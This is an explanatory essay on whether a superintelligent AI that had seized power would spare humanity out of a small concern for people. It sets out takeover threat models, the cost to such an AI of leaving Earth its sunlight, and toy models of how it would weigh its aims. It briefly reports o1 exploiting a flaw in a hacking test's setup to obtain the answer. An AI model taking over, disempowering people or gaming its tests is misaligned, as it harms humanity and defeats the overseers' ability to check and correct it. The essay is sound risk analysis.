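# Would a superintelligent AI with fixed values keep a small concern for humans?

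## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Researchers in the field worry about takeover, a failure in which AIs with their own aims gain effectively all power against their developers' intentions. They disagree about what would happen to people afterwards. Suppose, for simplicity, that a single AI is in charge. Most of its goals have nothing to do with humans, but it has a weak preference that people live. It controls the resources of the solar system and expects to control far more, so sparing humanity would take only a very small fraction of its resources. The question is whether this AI would leave people alive.

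One answer is that even a faint wish to keep humans alive would be enough, because granting it would take so few of the AI's resources. The opposing answer is that an AI powerful enough to take over will pursue its aims as far as it can, and that the result of pursuing a vague wish about people that far probably won't include living people.

### Where an AI's aims come from

A superintelligence is an AI far better than any human or human organisation at nearly all cognitive tasks. Like any agent, it would have final aims, which it pursues for their own sake, and instrumental aims, which it pursues because they serve the final ones. Nate Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, illustrates the difference with horses. Their numbers fell dramatically once cars arrived, and those that remain are there because some people enjoy having them. Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence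 Research Institute, expects people to lose their usefulness in the same way, since a sufficiently capable AI could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner. Human survival would then depend on the AI's final aims, unless some outside party rewarded it for sparing people, a possibility several of his critics take seriously. In this report, a small concern is a real but minor final aim that existing humans live and fare well. The definition is limited to existing humans because an AI that merely liked having human-like creatures around could do without the humans already here.

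Developers train a modern AI system rather than write such an aim into it. They first train a network with billions of adjustable numbers to predict enormous amounts of human text. They then score its behaviour on tasks, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Because the scores depend only on behaviour, an AI that wants people to fare well and one that wants people to say they are pleased will behave and score alike, as long as people say they are pleased mostly when they fare well. The second AI's aim is a proxy, meaning that it goes with what the developers intended in training but is not identical to it. Pursuing a proxy strongly can weaken or reverse its link to the intended goal, which alignment researchers call a Goodhart effect.

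Training may also produce goal-directed systems unintentionally, an idea that Grace (2022) includes in her outline of the standard case for catastrophe in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. It is harder to say what those systems' goals would be like. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the worry that training yields a complex tangle of alien drives which happen to produce highly rewarded behaviour. He finds this plausible, but he also gives a reason to expect less alien motives. An AI that learns from human text acquires concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early, so they are available when its motives form. The concept of genetic fitness, by contrast, was not available when natural selection shaped human motives, because humans lacked it until recently. Carlsmith grants that an AI could understand a concept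 without caring about it. Still, if he is right, it is more likely that at least one of the AI's drives concerns human welfare in roughly the human sense.

### Fixed values, coherence and power

An AI's aims may change after training through reflection, in which an agent examines, reconciles and restates its own aims. *Value systematization* describes this process as a trade-off between simplicity and keeping one's existing values. Its clearest example is utilitarians, who start from much the same moral intuitions as other people but come to care primarily about maximising welfare, and so accept conclusions that most people reject. A small concern for humans might survive this process, or a simpler aim might absorb it.

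Reflection tends to raise coherence, the degree to which an agent's choices fit one consistent ranking of outcomes, though it is disputed whether capable agents must become coherent. At some point the AI may have fixed values, meaning final aims that it no longer changes and protects against change. For example, an AI that wants forests expects that it would plant fewer of them if it stopped wanting them. That would be a loss by its present aims, so it has a reason to prevent the change.

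That reasoning applies to faint aims as well as strong ones. An AI with fixed values would guard its small concern for humans along with its other values, so fixed values alone don't threaten humans and may even help them. *Shouldn't we expect that ultimately the only thing selected for is mostly caring about long run power?* considers competition among successive generations of AIs, which could erode a small concern. Its author expects less erosion the fewer generations pass before coherent and patient agents appear.

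Optimisation power is how far an agent can push the world towards outcomes that score highly by its aims. A weak AI that aims for people to report that they are pleased has to please them, but a very powerful one has other ways of getting those reports.

The weight of an aim is how much it counts in the AI's overall evaluation of outcomes, while its share is the fraction of resources the AI spends on it. A parent may value a child's life above everything they own and still spend a modest part of their income on feeding the child, because food is cheap. An aim with some weight may also get no resources if every unit does more for the agent's other aims. An aim's share depends heavily on whether the aim is satiable, meaning that a limited amount of resources satisfies it fully or almost fully. The shares at issue here are tiny. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in a comment under *But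 why would the AI kill us?*, talks of trillionths, and a trillionth of humanity's present resources comes to about $100 a year.

### The two-outcome claim

Another commenter in the same thread gave, in a few sentences, an argument that would make a small concern nearly worthless as a ground for hope. Greater coherence brings more fixed values, and a very superintelligent AI with fixed values will satisfy them very strongly. The commenter thinks it "not very unlikely" that the AI cares a little about "something about humans". But an aim of this sort can go along with keeping humans alive and well at low intelligence and come apart from it at very high intelligence. What follows is a reconstruction, with the intermediate steps filled in and the conclusion put as an either-or:

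1. Training gives the AI an aim that concerns humans in some way, and in the situations the AI has met so far, this aim goes together with people being alive and well.
2. As the AI becomes more capable it becomes more coherent, until its values are fixed.
3. A superintelligence with fixed values pushes its aims, the one about humans included, to the extreme.
4. At that extreme, the best outcome by the learned aim either still contains thriving humans or contains something else instead.
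5. No partial concern survives in between: if the aim is slightly off, people do not get a slightly worse deal, they get nothing.
6. So the aim ends up either strongly satisfied, with humans thriving, or exposed as having tracked human welfare only while the AI was weak.

The argument depends on step 3, that the AI pursues a learned aim to its extreme, and on step 5, that no partial concern remains when it does.

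A superintelligence may well get the outcome that ranks highest by all its aims together, but step 3 wrongly infers from this that each aim reaches its own maximum. The best house a family can afford need not have the largest possible kitchen. If the small concern is satiable, meaning that it can be fully met (for example, by keeping these eight billion people alive and well), there may not be much of an extreme to push it to. The form of the concern matters too. One commenter under Soares's post thinks AIs trained on human culture are likely to acquire respect for the boundaries of whatever creatures already exist. This motive would give an AI a reason not to violate the boundaries of existing humans, but no reason to create more. Carlsmith similarly distinguishes motives that rank long-term outcomes from motives that apply to the agent's own actions, such as refusing to seize power. He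 guesses that the motives about actions are less dangerously fragile, though he says he is open to arguments that this is wrong.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded Soares's institute, and Soares give a more developed defence of something close to step 5 in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They distinguish two situations. In one, the AI has the full set of human values at a low weight, and acts on them once its other aims are saturated. In the other, it has only some human-like values, or distorted ones, so it has no correct version of human values to act on even then. They expect something like the second. To show how much one missing value can matter, they imagine a superintelligence that shares every human value except the liking for novelty; it would steer towards one "best" day repeated forever.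 They do not think this example is plausible. Yudkowsky expects a cruder failure, and in a comment that Carlsmith quotes he describes values that are only "sorta right on the training distribution" and whose maximum lies somewhere quite different.

Value fragility is the claim that a future intensely optimised for values slightly different from one's own would be worth little by one's own values. Even if this is true, it doesn't follow that humans would die. A future could be worth almost nothing compared with what was possible and still contain one planet on which people live well. Value fragility concerns the worth of the whole future, so we need a separate argument to determine whether it would include such a planet.

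One of the two possible outcomes is good for humans, so the dichotomy supports pessimism only if training is also unlikely to produce an aim that, taken to its extreme, includes thriving people. Soares accepts this premise and thinks that making an AI care about humans even a tiny bit, at the limit of capability and after reflection, is almost as hard as solving alignment entirely.

### Four fates of a small concern

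The first possibility is that the AI satisfies the concern in a way people welcome. People keep a habitable Earth, or something as good, and run their own lives there.

The AI may instead satisfy its concern for humans in a form they would reject. Yudkowsky and Soares list many ways this could happen, which they call illustrations, not predictions. In one, the AI grants every wish without safeguards until someone wishes for humanity's destruction. In another, it holds people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. In a third, it counts all life forms nearly equally as people and builds a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animal. Humans survive in only some of these futures. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect the AI's other aims to interfere with its concern for humans, much as people who want to preserve nature would still edit out the parasites that eat their hosts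 alive if they could.

An AI's concern for humans can also be real and accurate but be outweighed by other aims. Christiano's main reasons for expecting deaths are mostly of this kind. If powerful AIs fight each other, moving a few days faster may decide who wins, so an AI might wreck the human habitat or take what people need to live. He considers this the most likely way for humanity to die after a takeover. Weaker AIs might also kill a great many people during the takeover, long before any of them has fixed values. The two-outcome claim omits such cases, in which the AI neither satisfies its concern nor shows that the concern was a mere proxy. People could therefore die even if the claim is false.

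Finally, the AI may never have had any concern for humans. This case alone is the stated topic of Soares's post. He argues that an AI wholly indifferent to people would burn the biosphere for energy or enclose the sun, and that it would have a motive to remove a species that might build a rival superintelligence. Christiano thinks people could die from such indifference, but he considers this less likely than death through conflict, during the takeover, or from AI preferences that clash with human survival.

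Yudkowsky and Soares expect the concern to be absent or distorted, although Soares considers it moderately likely that an AI cares a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans". Christiano thinks preferences form messily and sees many ways for an AI to care a little about the civilisation that created it. He puts the chance that a takeover involves billions of deaths closer to 50 per cent than 99. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research who also commented under *But why would the AI kill us?*, started from similar odds. He later lowered his estimate of mass death, partly because he thinks AIs may be slightly cooperative for moral or decision-theoretic reasons. Carlsmith accepts that if an AI's values rank long-term outcomes and are not exactly right, optimising them extremely hard leaves a roughly valueless world, but he makes an exception for values that put "non-trivial weight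 on something exactly right". The hope for a small concern depends on that exception, and he does not say how small a weight must be to count as trivial.

### Survival and control

People could survive without deciding what happens to the world. If an AI left humanity alone on one planet, people would live but lose nearly everything else they might have had. Yudkowsky and Soares call this a terrarium, and a tragedy on a cosmic scale even if the people inside are happy. Soares says he is not arguing with high confidence against "a small future on a spare asteroid-turned-computer", and that he has thought little about such outcomes because they matter so little compared with the rest of the universe. Christiano also cares whether humanity builds a flourishing civilisation, and finds the risk unacceptable whether the chance of billions dying is 10 per cent or 90. Greenblatt is more hopeful about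 survival but thinks it would be insane to rely on it.

A participant in the thread objected to treating the survival question as unimportant, because most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. The participant added that telling people they will almost certainly die, if this is false, is misleading in the way exaggerated climate warnings are. Soares rejected the charge and doubts that people would still have those priorities on reflection.

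Greenblatt and Soares also use "survive" differently, so they could agree on every physical detail of a future and still disagree about whether anyone had survived it. Greenblatt does not count it as killing if an AI preserves everyone's brains and revives the people later. Soares allows that an AI might store human brain-states and sell them to aliens, but he thinks every plausible future for humanity involves something he would call death. He also does not count an "optimized" facsimile of humanity as people left alive.

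## Earth's sunlight: what sparing humanity would cost an AI

The wholly indifferent AI in Soares's post has uses for the resources people need to live, though it gains nothing from killing people in itself.

An AI could burn living matter for energy. Soares recalls, from a calculation he says he hasn't checked in years, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. On that figure, burning the whole biosphere would yield about as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun in ten days, or less than the Sun emits in half a millisecond. The AI could take this small amount as well as the Sun's output, so all that matters is whether the biosphere yields more energy than it takes to collect.

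Humans might build a rival superintelligence, and Soares thinks it would be easier for the AI to take people apart than to make everything it owns safe against that rival. A participant in the thread replied that guarding people would also take few resources, since several superintelligent AI police per person would need little energy compared with the people themselves.

People could also die as a by-product of growth. Christiano thinks a climate ruined by rapid industrialisation is both more important and easier to imagine than an enclosed Sun. Waste heat alone could ruin the climate. *Welfare biology and AI*, an essay on what superintelligence would mean for wild animals, calculates that waste heat equal to 1 per cent of the sunlight Earth absorbs, or roughly a hundred times humanity's present energy use, would warm the planet by about 0.7 degrees. A thousand times present use would warm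 it by about 7 degrees, and an industry that doubled every year would reach that level in a decade.

Each of these gains is small for an AI that can harvest a star. But if the AI places no value on human survival, it has no reason to give up even a tiny gain to preserve us. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, another page of their book's online supplement, by noting that you almost certainly don't keep a pile of forty-one stones at home, even though it would take almost no effort.

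### One part in 2.2 billion

The best-known calculation of what an AI would give up to spare humanity is in Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). He was answering effective accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible. Some of them argue that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Yudkowsky supposes that the AI builds a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors that captures the Sun's light, and asks what it would lose by leaving a hole so that sunlight still reaches Earth.

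Imagine a sphere centred on the Sun with Earth on its surface. Earth blocks a disc of area πR², where R is its radius, about 6.4 million metres. The sphere has area 4πd², where d is Earth's distance from the Sun, about 150 billion metres. Earth's fraction of the light is therefore

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or one part in 2.2 billion. Yudkowsky compares this with asking Bernard Arnault, whose fortune he puts at $170 billion, for $77. Arnault can easily afford it, but he won't send you the money.

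Several readers disliked the comparison. One pointed out that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity. Another, commenting on the LessWrong forum's copy of the essay, *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, objected that Arnault refuses partly because he can't give $77 to everyone. That would cost over $600 billion, whereas the AI would have to spare only one Earth. A third suggested a different story, in which Arnault seizes your company, which earned $77 a year, and builds it into one that earns $170 billion, and you ask to keep the $77 as a pension. Against this, someone argued that every other species and every earlier AI could make a similar request.

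These are reasonable points about whether an AI would want to spare people, but Yudkowsky explicitly limits the essay to an AI that doesn't want to. Even if Arnault spent his whole fortune on random $77 purchases, he could make only about 2.2 billion of them. There are far more things to buy than that, so any particular one would probably go unbought. Yudkowsky adds that if the AI did care, the solar system wouldn't need to be large. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, which is about two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output. (This leaves out the energy lost in growing food and the cost of maintaining somewhere to live.)

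The calculation also assumes that the AI always has a use for more energy. Yudkowsky thinks it would, even if only one in a hundred of its aims were always served a little better by a little more energy. He also argues that an AI content with a good-enough result might build a successor that isn't, because doing so would also get a good-enough result. He cites o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, as an early sign of such tenacity. In a hacking test whose target program had failed to start, o1 found a flaw in the test set-up and used it to launch a new copy of the program that output the answer.

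That is evidence of persistence on a set task, which is far weaker than wanting unlimited energy. One LessWrong commenter offered HexHex, a program that plays the board game Hex, as a counterexample. Its developers had trouble getting it to finish won games quickly, because they had trained it only to win. An AI with only aims of this kind might leave most of the sunlight alone. But a single open-ended aim would be enough to change that, so the assumption seems plausible for an AI with many aims.

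### A gap that follows Earth

The figure of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ counts only the light that falls on Earth. Leaving a hole for that light in a swarm of solar collectors is complicated, because Earth moves and collectors nearer the Sun orbit faster than Earth does. *Welfare biology and AI* considers a swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun and describes two solutions.

One is to keep a ring empty all the way round, so that no collector ever comes between Earth and the Sun. If the Sun were a point, the ring would only have to be as wide as Earth looks from the Sun. On a sphere at Earth's distance, that is a band of length 2πd and width 2R. Dividing its area by the area of the sphere gives

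(2πd × 2R) / 4πd² = R / d ≈ 4.3 × 10⁻⁵.

On a smaller sphere the band narrows in proportion, so the fraction stays the same. It is about one part in 23,000, which is 4d/R, or roughly 94,000, times the original figure. The essay at one point mistakenly gives the loss as a hundred-thousandth of the swarm's output. At this fraction, Arnault would have to give up about $7 million.

However, as one LessWrong commenter remarked in passing, the Sun is not a point. This matters a lot for collectors close to it. The light that Earth receives fills a cone that narrows from the Sun's radius of 700,000 kilometres to Earth's 6,400. Mercury's orbit is about 39 per cent of the way from the Sun to Earth, where the cone's radius is still about 430,000 kilometres. To leave Earth's view of the Sun completely clear, the empty ring in a sphere of collectors there would have to extend that far on each side of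 its centre line. Since Mercury's orbit has a radius of 58 million kilometres, the ring would take up about 0.7 per cent of the sphere, or over a billion dollars on Arnault's scale. The lower figure holds only for a sphere close to Earth's orbit, although collectors further out could catch much of the light that passed through the ring and missed Earth.

Freely orbiting collectors also cannot keep the ring empty, because every free orbit around the Sun crosses the plane of Earth's orbit twice per lap. The AI would need a rigid shell, or very thin collectors held up by the pressure of sunlight.

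The other solution is to give the collectors thrusters so they can move aside when they would block Earth's light. *Welfare biology and AI* again puts the lost area at 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sphere, plus extra mass and construction time. When the Sun's actual size is included, the moving gap at Mercury's distance is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere. Either design also needs upkeep because collectors fail and drift. An AI that had stopped caring about Earth would have no reason to replace or redirect them.

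The swarm could also heat Earth, because it must radiate away the energy it absorbs. A LessWrong commenter noted that Earth would receive about as much infrared radiation from the collectors as it now receives sunlight. Doubling the energy Earth absorbs would make it roughly 50 degrees hotter. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, finds that Earth could remain habitable with a sphere of solar cells only if the sphere extended beyond Earth's orbit. A partial sphere at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun would generate 4 per cent of the Sun's power and warm Earth by less than 3 degrees. This design also depends on the supply of materials and the need to keep solar cells cool, so we can't infer from it what a superintelligence would have to give up. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI could probably preserve Earth, with some effort, by aiming the heat elsewhere.

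Sparing humanity could therefore mean giving up anywhere from less than a billionth to nearly a hundredth of the Sun's output, depending on the engineering. An AI indifferent to humans would refuse to give up even the smaller amount.

### Why trade would not pay for the sunlight

Perhaps humans could buy their sunlight. David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage is the usual basis for this hope, since it shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky works through an example with two imaginary countries, each of which wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns:

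| | Hours for 10 hot dogs | Hours for 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs and swaps 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's 45 hot dogs. Both countries save time, although Freedonia is faster at everything.

The law compares trading with not trading. It assumes that both sides continue to exist and keep what they have, so it doesn't cover the option of taking the other side's land. For trade to save Earth, humans would have to turn their sunlight into something worth more to the AI than whatever it could make from the same sunlight. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could. He notes that horses can still do useful work, but that work isn't always worth the hay they eat. He also compares relying on trade to trying to sell Arnault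 an Oreo for $77. Even if Arnault were willing to pay that much for a cookie, he could buy one for less elsewhere.

One LessWrong commenter replied that this leaves out the resources that fighting would use up. The commenter argued that workers trade with billionaires, and countries with almost no army don't get invaded, because war usually takes more resources than a compromise. The commenter expects AIs to arise within an existing system of law and property, and thinks they could get rich inside it. Others answered that sufficiently advanced technology would let AIs kill people using almost no resources. One of them added that once AIs produced everything of value while humans lived on rents and taxes, the AIs would only need to coordinate to end that arrangement.

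If the commenter is right about war, an AI might never attempt a takeover. But that matters less after a takeover, when the AI has effectively all the power. By then it has already suffered most of the losses from fighting, and people can do little to make it harder for the AI to take their sunlight.

### Why delay costs more than sunlight

*Welfare biology and AI* borrows a construction plan in which machines dismantle Mercury for material over 31 years. Because the work grows exponentially, Earth's sunlight hardly changes for the first 27 years. Long before then, an AI that wanted to spare people would have to limit its industry on Earth to keep the planet habitable, until enough of that industry had moved into space. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the AI would start out on Earth, where it could boil off the oceans to cool its computers and turn rock into interstellar probes.

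Christiano guesses that this would slow the AI by closer to a month than a year. On views like Soares's, which he finds implausible, he says the delay would be more like hours or days. He puts the total gain from killing humans at between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion of the AI's resources. Greenblatt reaches similar figures in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He thinks the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year, and that it would probably be the AI's largest loss from sparing humans.

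A delay at the beginning pushes back everything the AI does afterwards. The expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach, so an AI that sets out later can reach fewer of them. As a rough check, suppose the reachable resources shrink over about ten billion years. A one-month delay is then about one part in 120 billion of that time, and a one-year delay is one part in ten billion. Both are below a billionth, as Greenblatt's estimate requires.

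Leaving Earth its sunlight, by contrast, would deprive the AI of part of one star's output. A LessWrong commenter objected that Yudkowsky's fraction overstates the loss by a factor of about 10²⁰, because the AI would also have the rest of the reachable universe. If so, Earth's sunlight is about 5 × 10⁻³⁰ of the total, and even the 0.7 per cent ring is less than 10⁻²². The AI would lose at least ten billion times as much from a month's delay as from either.

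The price also depends on what the AI preserves:

| What the AI gives up or preserves | Cost | As a fraction of | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power for eight billion human bodies | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | the Sun's output | Yudkowsky's 800 gigawatts |
| Light that falls on Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | the Sun's output | Yudkowsky |
| Empty ring, with the Sun as a point | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | the Sun's output | *Welfare biology and AI* |
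| Empty ring at Mercury's distance, with the Sun at full size | 7 × 10⁻³ | the Sun's output | geometry above |
| All gains from killing humans | 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁹ | the AI's resources | Christiano |
| A habitable Earth | probably under 10⁻⁹ | long-run resources | Greenblatt |
| People kept only as uploads | perhaps 10⁻¹² | long-run resources | Greenblatt |

An upload is a digital copy of a person's brain that runs on a computer. Greenblatt counts an upload as a death unless the person consents or would accept it on reflection. The way to "spare" humanity that takes the fewest resources could therefore be one that many people would refuse. Keeping people alive in their bodies without preserving Earth would take more resources than uploading them but fewer than preserving Earth, so an AI with very little concern for humans might boil the oceans and house people in a shelter.

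These estimates are guesses about technology nobody has built, and they assume the AI is patient. If it discounted the future at 3 per cent a year, as a human investor might, it would lose about 0.25 per cent of everything it valued by waiting a month, which is millions of times more than a billionth. Greenblatt thinks such impatience would also make a takeover less likely, since an impatient AI has less to gain from a distant future and more reason to accept a deal now. The conflicts between AIs that worry Christiano could also increase the loss, since an AI that paused for a month might lose a substantial part of its resources to rivals.

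### Zero concern and almost zero concern

An AI that doesn't care about people might still spare them because someone else would reward it. It might one day meet aliens who judge it by how it treated its creators, or suspect that it is in a simulation designed to test this. One commenter asked whether the AI wouldn't put the chance of such a test well above 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Sparing humanity would take so little of the AI's resources that even a faint possibility could be enough, if the reward were large. But someone has to want humans in particular to survive, and the size of the solar system doesn't explain why anyone would. A reply in the thread under Soares's post asks why distant benefactors would spend resources on us when they could use them for so many other things.

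Yudkowsky is right on one narrow point: if the AI has no concern for humans and expects no reward for sparing them, it won't spare them even if doing so takes a thousandth of the resources. Christiano's argument is about an AI with slightly more than zero concern. He thinks killing people would gain the AI so few resources that even a tiny preference for or against their survival would outweigh the gain.

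An AI might still never act on a preference that small. Greenblatt notes that human organisations almost never get around to goals that take very few resources, matter very little to them and are unrelated to their other work. He thinks it is plausible but unlikely that an AI would neglect humanity in this way, partly because an AI running a vast industrial expansion may be better able to attend to small goals. If he is right, and the AI is patient and faces no pressure from rivals, its willingness to devote a billionth of its resources to humans could be enough to keep people alive.

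## An AI with two aims: when a small weight keeps humans alive

Greenblatt estimates that keeping Earth habitable would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's resources. Whether the AI sets them aside depends on how its concern for humans enters its decisions, which a toy model can illustrate. Suppose an AI has one unit of resources and two aims: a main aim that has nothing to do with people, and a small concern for humans. It gives humans a fraction h and uses the other 1 − h for its main aim. The AI is coherent in the sense that it scores every possible h and picks the one with the highest score.

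This model is only an illustration. A real AI would have many aims, and nobody knows what formula would describe them. But the AI's coherence and power stay constant in the model, so any change in the outcome for humans must come from its aims.

### When every unit counts the same

An aim is linear if twice the resources serve it twice as well. Suppose both aims are linear, with weight w on humans and 1 − w on the main aim. The score is then

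(1 − w)(1 − h) + wh = (1 − w) − (1 − 2w)h.

If w is below one half, then 1 − 2w is positive and anything the AI gives to humans lowers the score, so it gives them nothing, whether the weight is a millionth or 49 per cent. At a weight of 51 per cent, the AI gives humans everything.

A commenter on Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research made the same point with fruit. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05, and who never tires of peaches, would spend the whole fruit budget on peaches rather than 1 per cent of it on apples. The commenter concluded that a small amount of motivation doesn't matter by default, and would matter only if the AI also had something like diminishing returns or a taste for variety.

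An AI can also act on a minor aim because its choices are partly random. The commenter imagined an AI that picks options at random but favours the ones it values more, so it occasionally chooses to preserve Earth. If preserving Earth takes many steps, the AI has many chances to switch to something else. With a one in a hundred chance of choosing Earth at each of five steps, it completes the plan once in ten billion attempts. Such an AI might seem slightly kind when asked for a quick choice but almost never carry out the plan. Making this AI more coherent would remove its small concern for humans, because that concern affected its behaviour only through the randomness in its choices.

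Linearity is a strong assumption, though. Carlsmith points out that the usual picture of a misaligned AI, one that turns everything into paperclips, combines several assumptions: that the AI's values are linear in resources, that it cares about all future times equally, and that it cares about only one thing. He grants that the most resource-hungry part of an AI's values will eventually take up most of its resources, but he regards the claim that any part is resource-hungry at all as a further substantive hypothesis. An AI might get 99 per cent of the utility available to it from a very small amount of resources, and need the galaxies only for the last 1 per cent.

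Carlsmith is interested in this because it would affect the AI's incentives to take over. It also changes the model's result. Suppose a negligible amount of resources gives the main aim 99 per cent of its value, and the last 1 per cent grows in proportion to the remaining resources spent on it. Beyond that initial amount, each unit adds 0.01(1 − w) to the score if the AI spends it on the main aim and w if it spends it on humans. Spending on humans adds more once w exceeds about 0.0099. An AI that put a weight of 1 per cent on humans would therefore give them almost everything, whereas it gave them nothing when its main aim was linear throughout.

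So we can infer very little from a weight alone. We also have to know how much the next unit of resources would advance each aim.

### When the first units matter most

Perhaps the main aim is linear but the concern for humans has diminishing returns, so that the first resources help people a lot and later ones help less. One simple form uses a square root:

score = (1 − h) + w√h.

Here w is the value of giving humans everything, compared with giving everything to the main aim. The score is highest where its slope is zero:

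−1 + w / (2√h) = 0, so √h = w/2 and h = w²/4.

The AI now always gives humans something, but not much. With a weight of a millionth, it gives them 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ of the resources. If a habitable Earth needs a billionth, that is a four-thousandth of what people need, and they can't live on it. An AI that understood this would compare giving the full billionth with giving nothing. If w is the weight and c is the share needed, the AI gives c when w√c is greater than c, so w must be greater than √c, or about one part in 32,000.

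The square root is an arbitrary choice, and the result is very sensitive to it. If the human aim is worth w times h to the power a, the same calculation gives h = (aw)^(1/(1 − a)). With a weight of a millionth:

| Returns on the human aim | Share that humans receive | Enough for a price of 10⁻⁹? |
|---|---:|---|
| Linear (a = 1) | 0 | no |
| a = 0.9 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶¹ | no |
| Square root (a = 0.5) | 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ | no |
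| a = 0.1 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ | yes |
| Logarithmic | 10⁻⁶ | yes |

In the last row, the score is (1 − h) + w ln h. Its slope, −1 + w/h, is zero when h = w, so the share equals the weight. People seem to have this result in mind when they assume that an AI that cares a millionth as much about humans as about its other aim will spend a millionth of its resources on them.

But the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so this AI would sacrifice almost everything to avoid leaving humans with nothing, which hardly counts as a small concern. We can fix the formula by writing w ln(1 + h/s), where s is the amount of resources at which returns begin to tail off. The best choice is then h = w − s if w is greater than s, and zero otherwise. If w is a millionth, humans get almost exactly a millionth when s is a billionth, and nothing when s is a thousandth.

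A concern for the eight billion people already alive would have a small s, since a few resources go a long way towards meeting it, while a wish for as many humans as possible would have a large s. The more ambitious wish is therefore less likely to receive any resources when its weight is small.

### When the AI's drives strike a bargain

A share equal to the weight can also arise in another way. Suppose training leaves the AI with several drives that pull towards different outcomes, and that it combines them as if they were parties to a negotiation. The mathematician John Nash proposed a solution for such problems, which is to choose the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would have without one. If the parties have unequal bargaining power, each gain gets an exponent. In the model, the AI would maximise

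(1 − h)¹⁻ʷ × hʷ.

The logarithm of this product is (1 − w) ln(1 − h) + w ln h. Its slope is zero when w/h = (1 − w)/(1 − h), which again gives h = w. Even though both drives are linear in resources, a drive with a millionth of the bargaining power gets a millionth of the resources, a thousand times what keeping Earth habitable is assumed to require.

Adding the two aims gave humans nothing, so it matters a lot whether the AI adds or multiplies them. Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025), in *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*, discuss the same choice for engineers who have to divide water or road space among people with conflicting interests. Their answer, which draws on social choice theory, depends on whether one party's gains can be meaningfully compared with another's. If all gains can be put on a common scale, the standard axioms lead to a weighted sum. If each party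 has its own arbitrary scale, no rule satisfies those axioms, but a slightly weaker set leads to a weighted product of gains measured from a fixed reference outcome.

In their irrigation example, each farmer holds some water rights and gains a certain amount from each litre. The weighted product divides the water in proportion to the rights, regardless of the gain per litre, so a farmer whose crops benefit ten times as much from each litre gets no extra water. Under a weighted sum, that farmer could get all of it.

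If an AI's drives worked like this, the weight on humans would reserve some resources for them, however much more those resources would add to the main aim. But a fully coherent agent has already put all its aims on one scale, which seems to favour the sum. A commenter under Greenblatt's notes argued similarly that proportional caring makes sense for humans and for "parliaments of subagents" but fits badly with a generic AI trained by reinforcement learning. An AI could still be coherent and divide its resources by the product, since the product also ranks every h from best to worst, but I don't expect coherence alone to lead it to do so.

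The exact share also depends on how each drive's utility grows with its share. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) works through a bargain between equals in which one party's utility is its share and the other's is the square root of its share. Nash's solution gives the linear party two thirds. The other party gets only one third because each extra unit adds less to its utility than the last. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both parties the same fraction of the most they could each have gained, raises the second party's share to about 38 per cent. If the square-root party has a bargaining weight of w in Nash's solution, it gets w/(2 − w), or roughly half its weight when w is small. Humans would do far better from this bargain than from adding the same two aims, which left them with a share of 2.5 × 10⁻¹³.

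The outcome also depends on what the drives bargain over. According to *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025), Nash's rule ignores many differences in need and so allocates resources at random in many one-off problems. If the drives bargain over Earth alone, and Earth can't be divided, the best they can do is hold a lottery in which the human aim is chosen with probability w, so with a weight of a millionth, people almost certainly die.

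Humans do much better if the AI's two drives bargain over everything at once. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) includes a theorem on when two bargainers both gain from splitting one good into two parts that they value differently, since each can take more of the part it values more. Earth matters a great deal to the concern for humans but very little to the main aim. Let w be the weight on the concern for humans, p the probability that humans keep Earth, and c the fraction of all resources this would take. The AI maximises (1 − cp)¹⁻ʷ × pʷ, which gives p = 1 whenever w is at least c. If c is a billionth, a weight of a millionth therefore saves Earth for certain. If w is less than c, p = w/c, so with the same c a weight of a trillionth gives humans one chance in a thousand.

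*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) presents a more abstract theory of how drives could merge into one agent. It represents each subagent as a probability distribution that puts high probability on the outcomes the subagent favours. The utility of an outcome to a subagent is the logarithm of the probability the subagent gives it. The merged agent's distribution is either a weighted average or a weighted product of the subagents' distributions. A subagent benefits if its expected utility is higher under the merged distribution than under its own.

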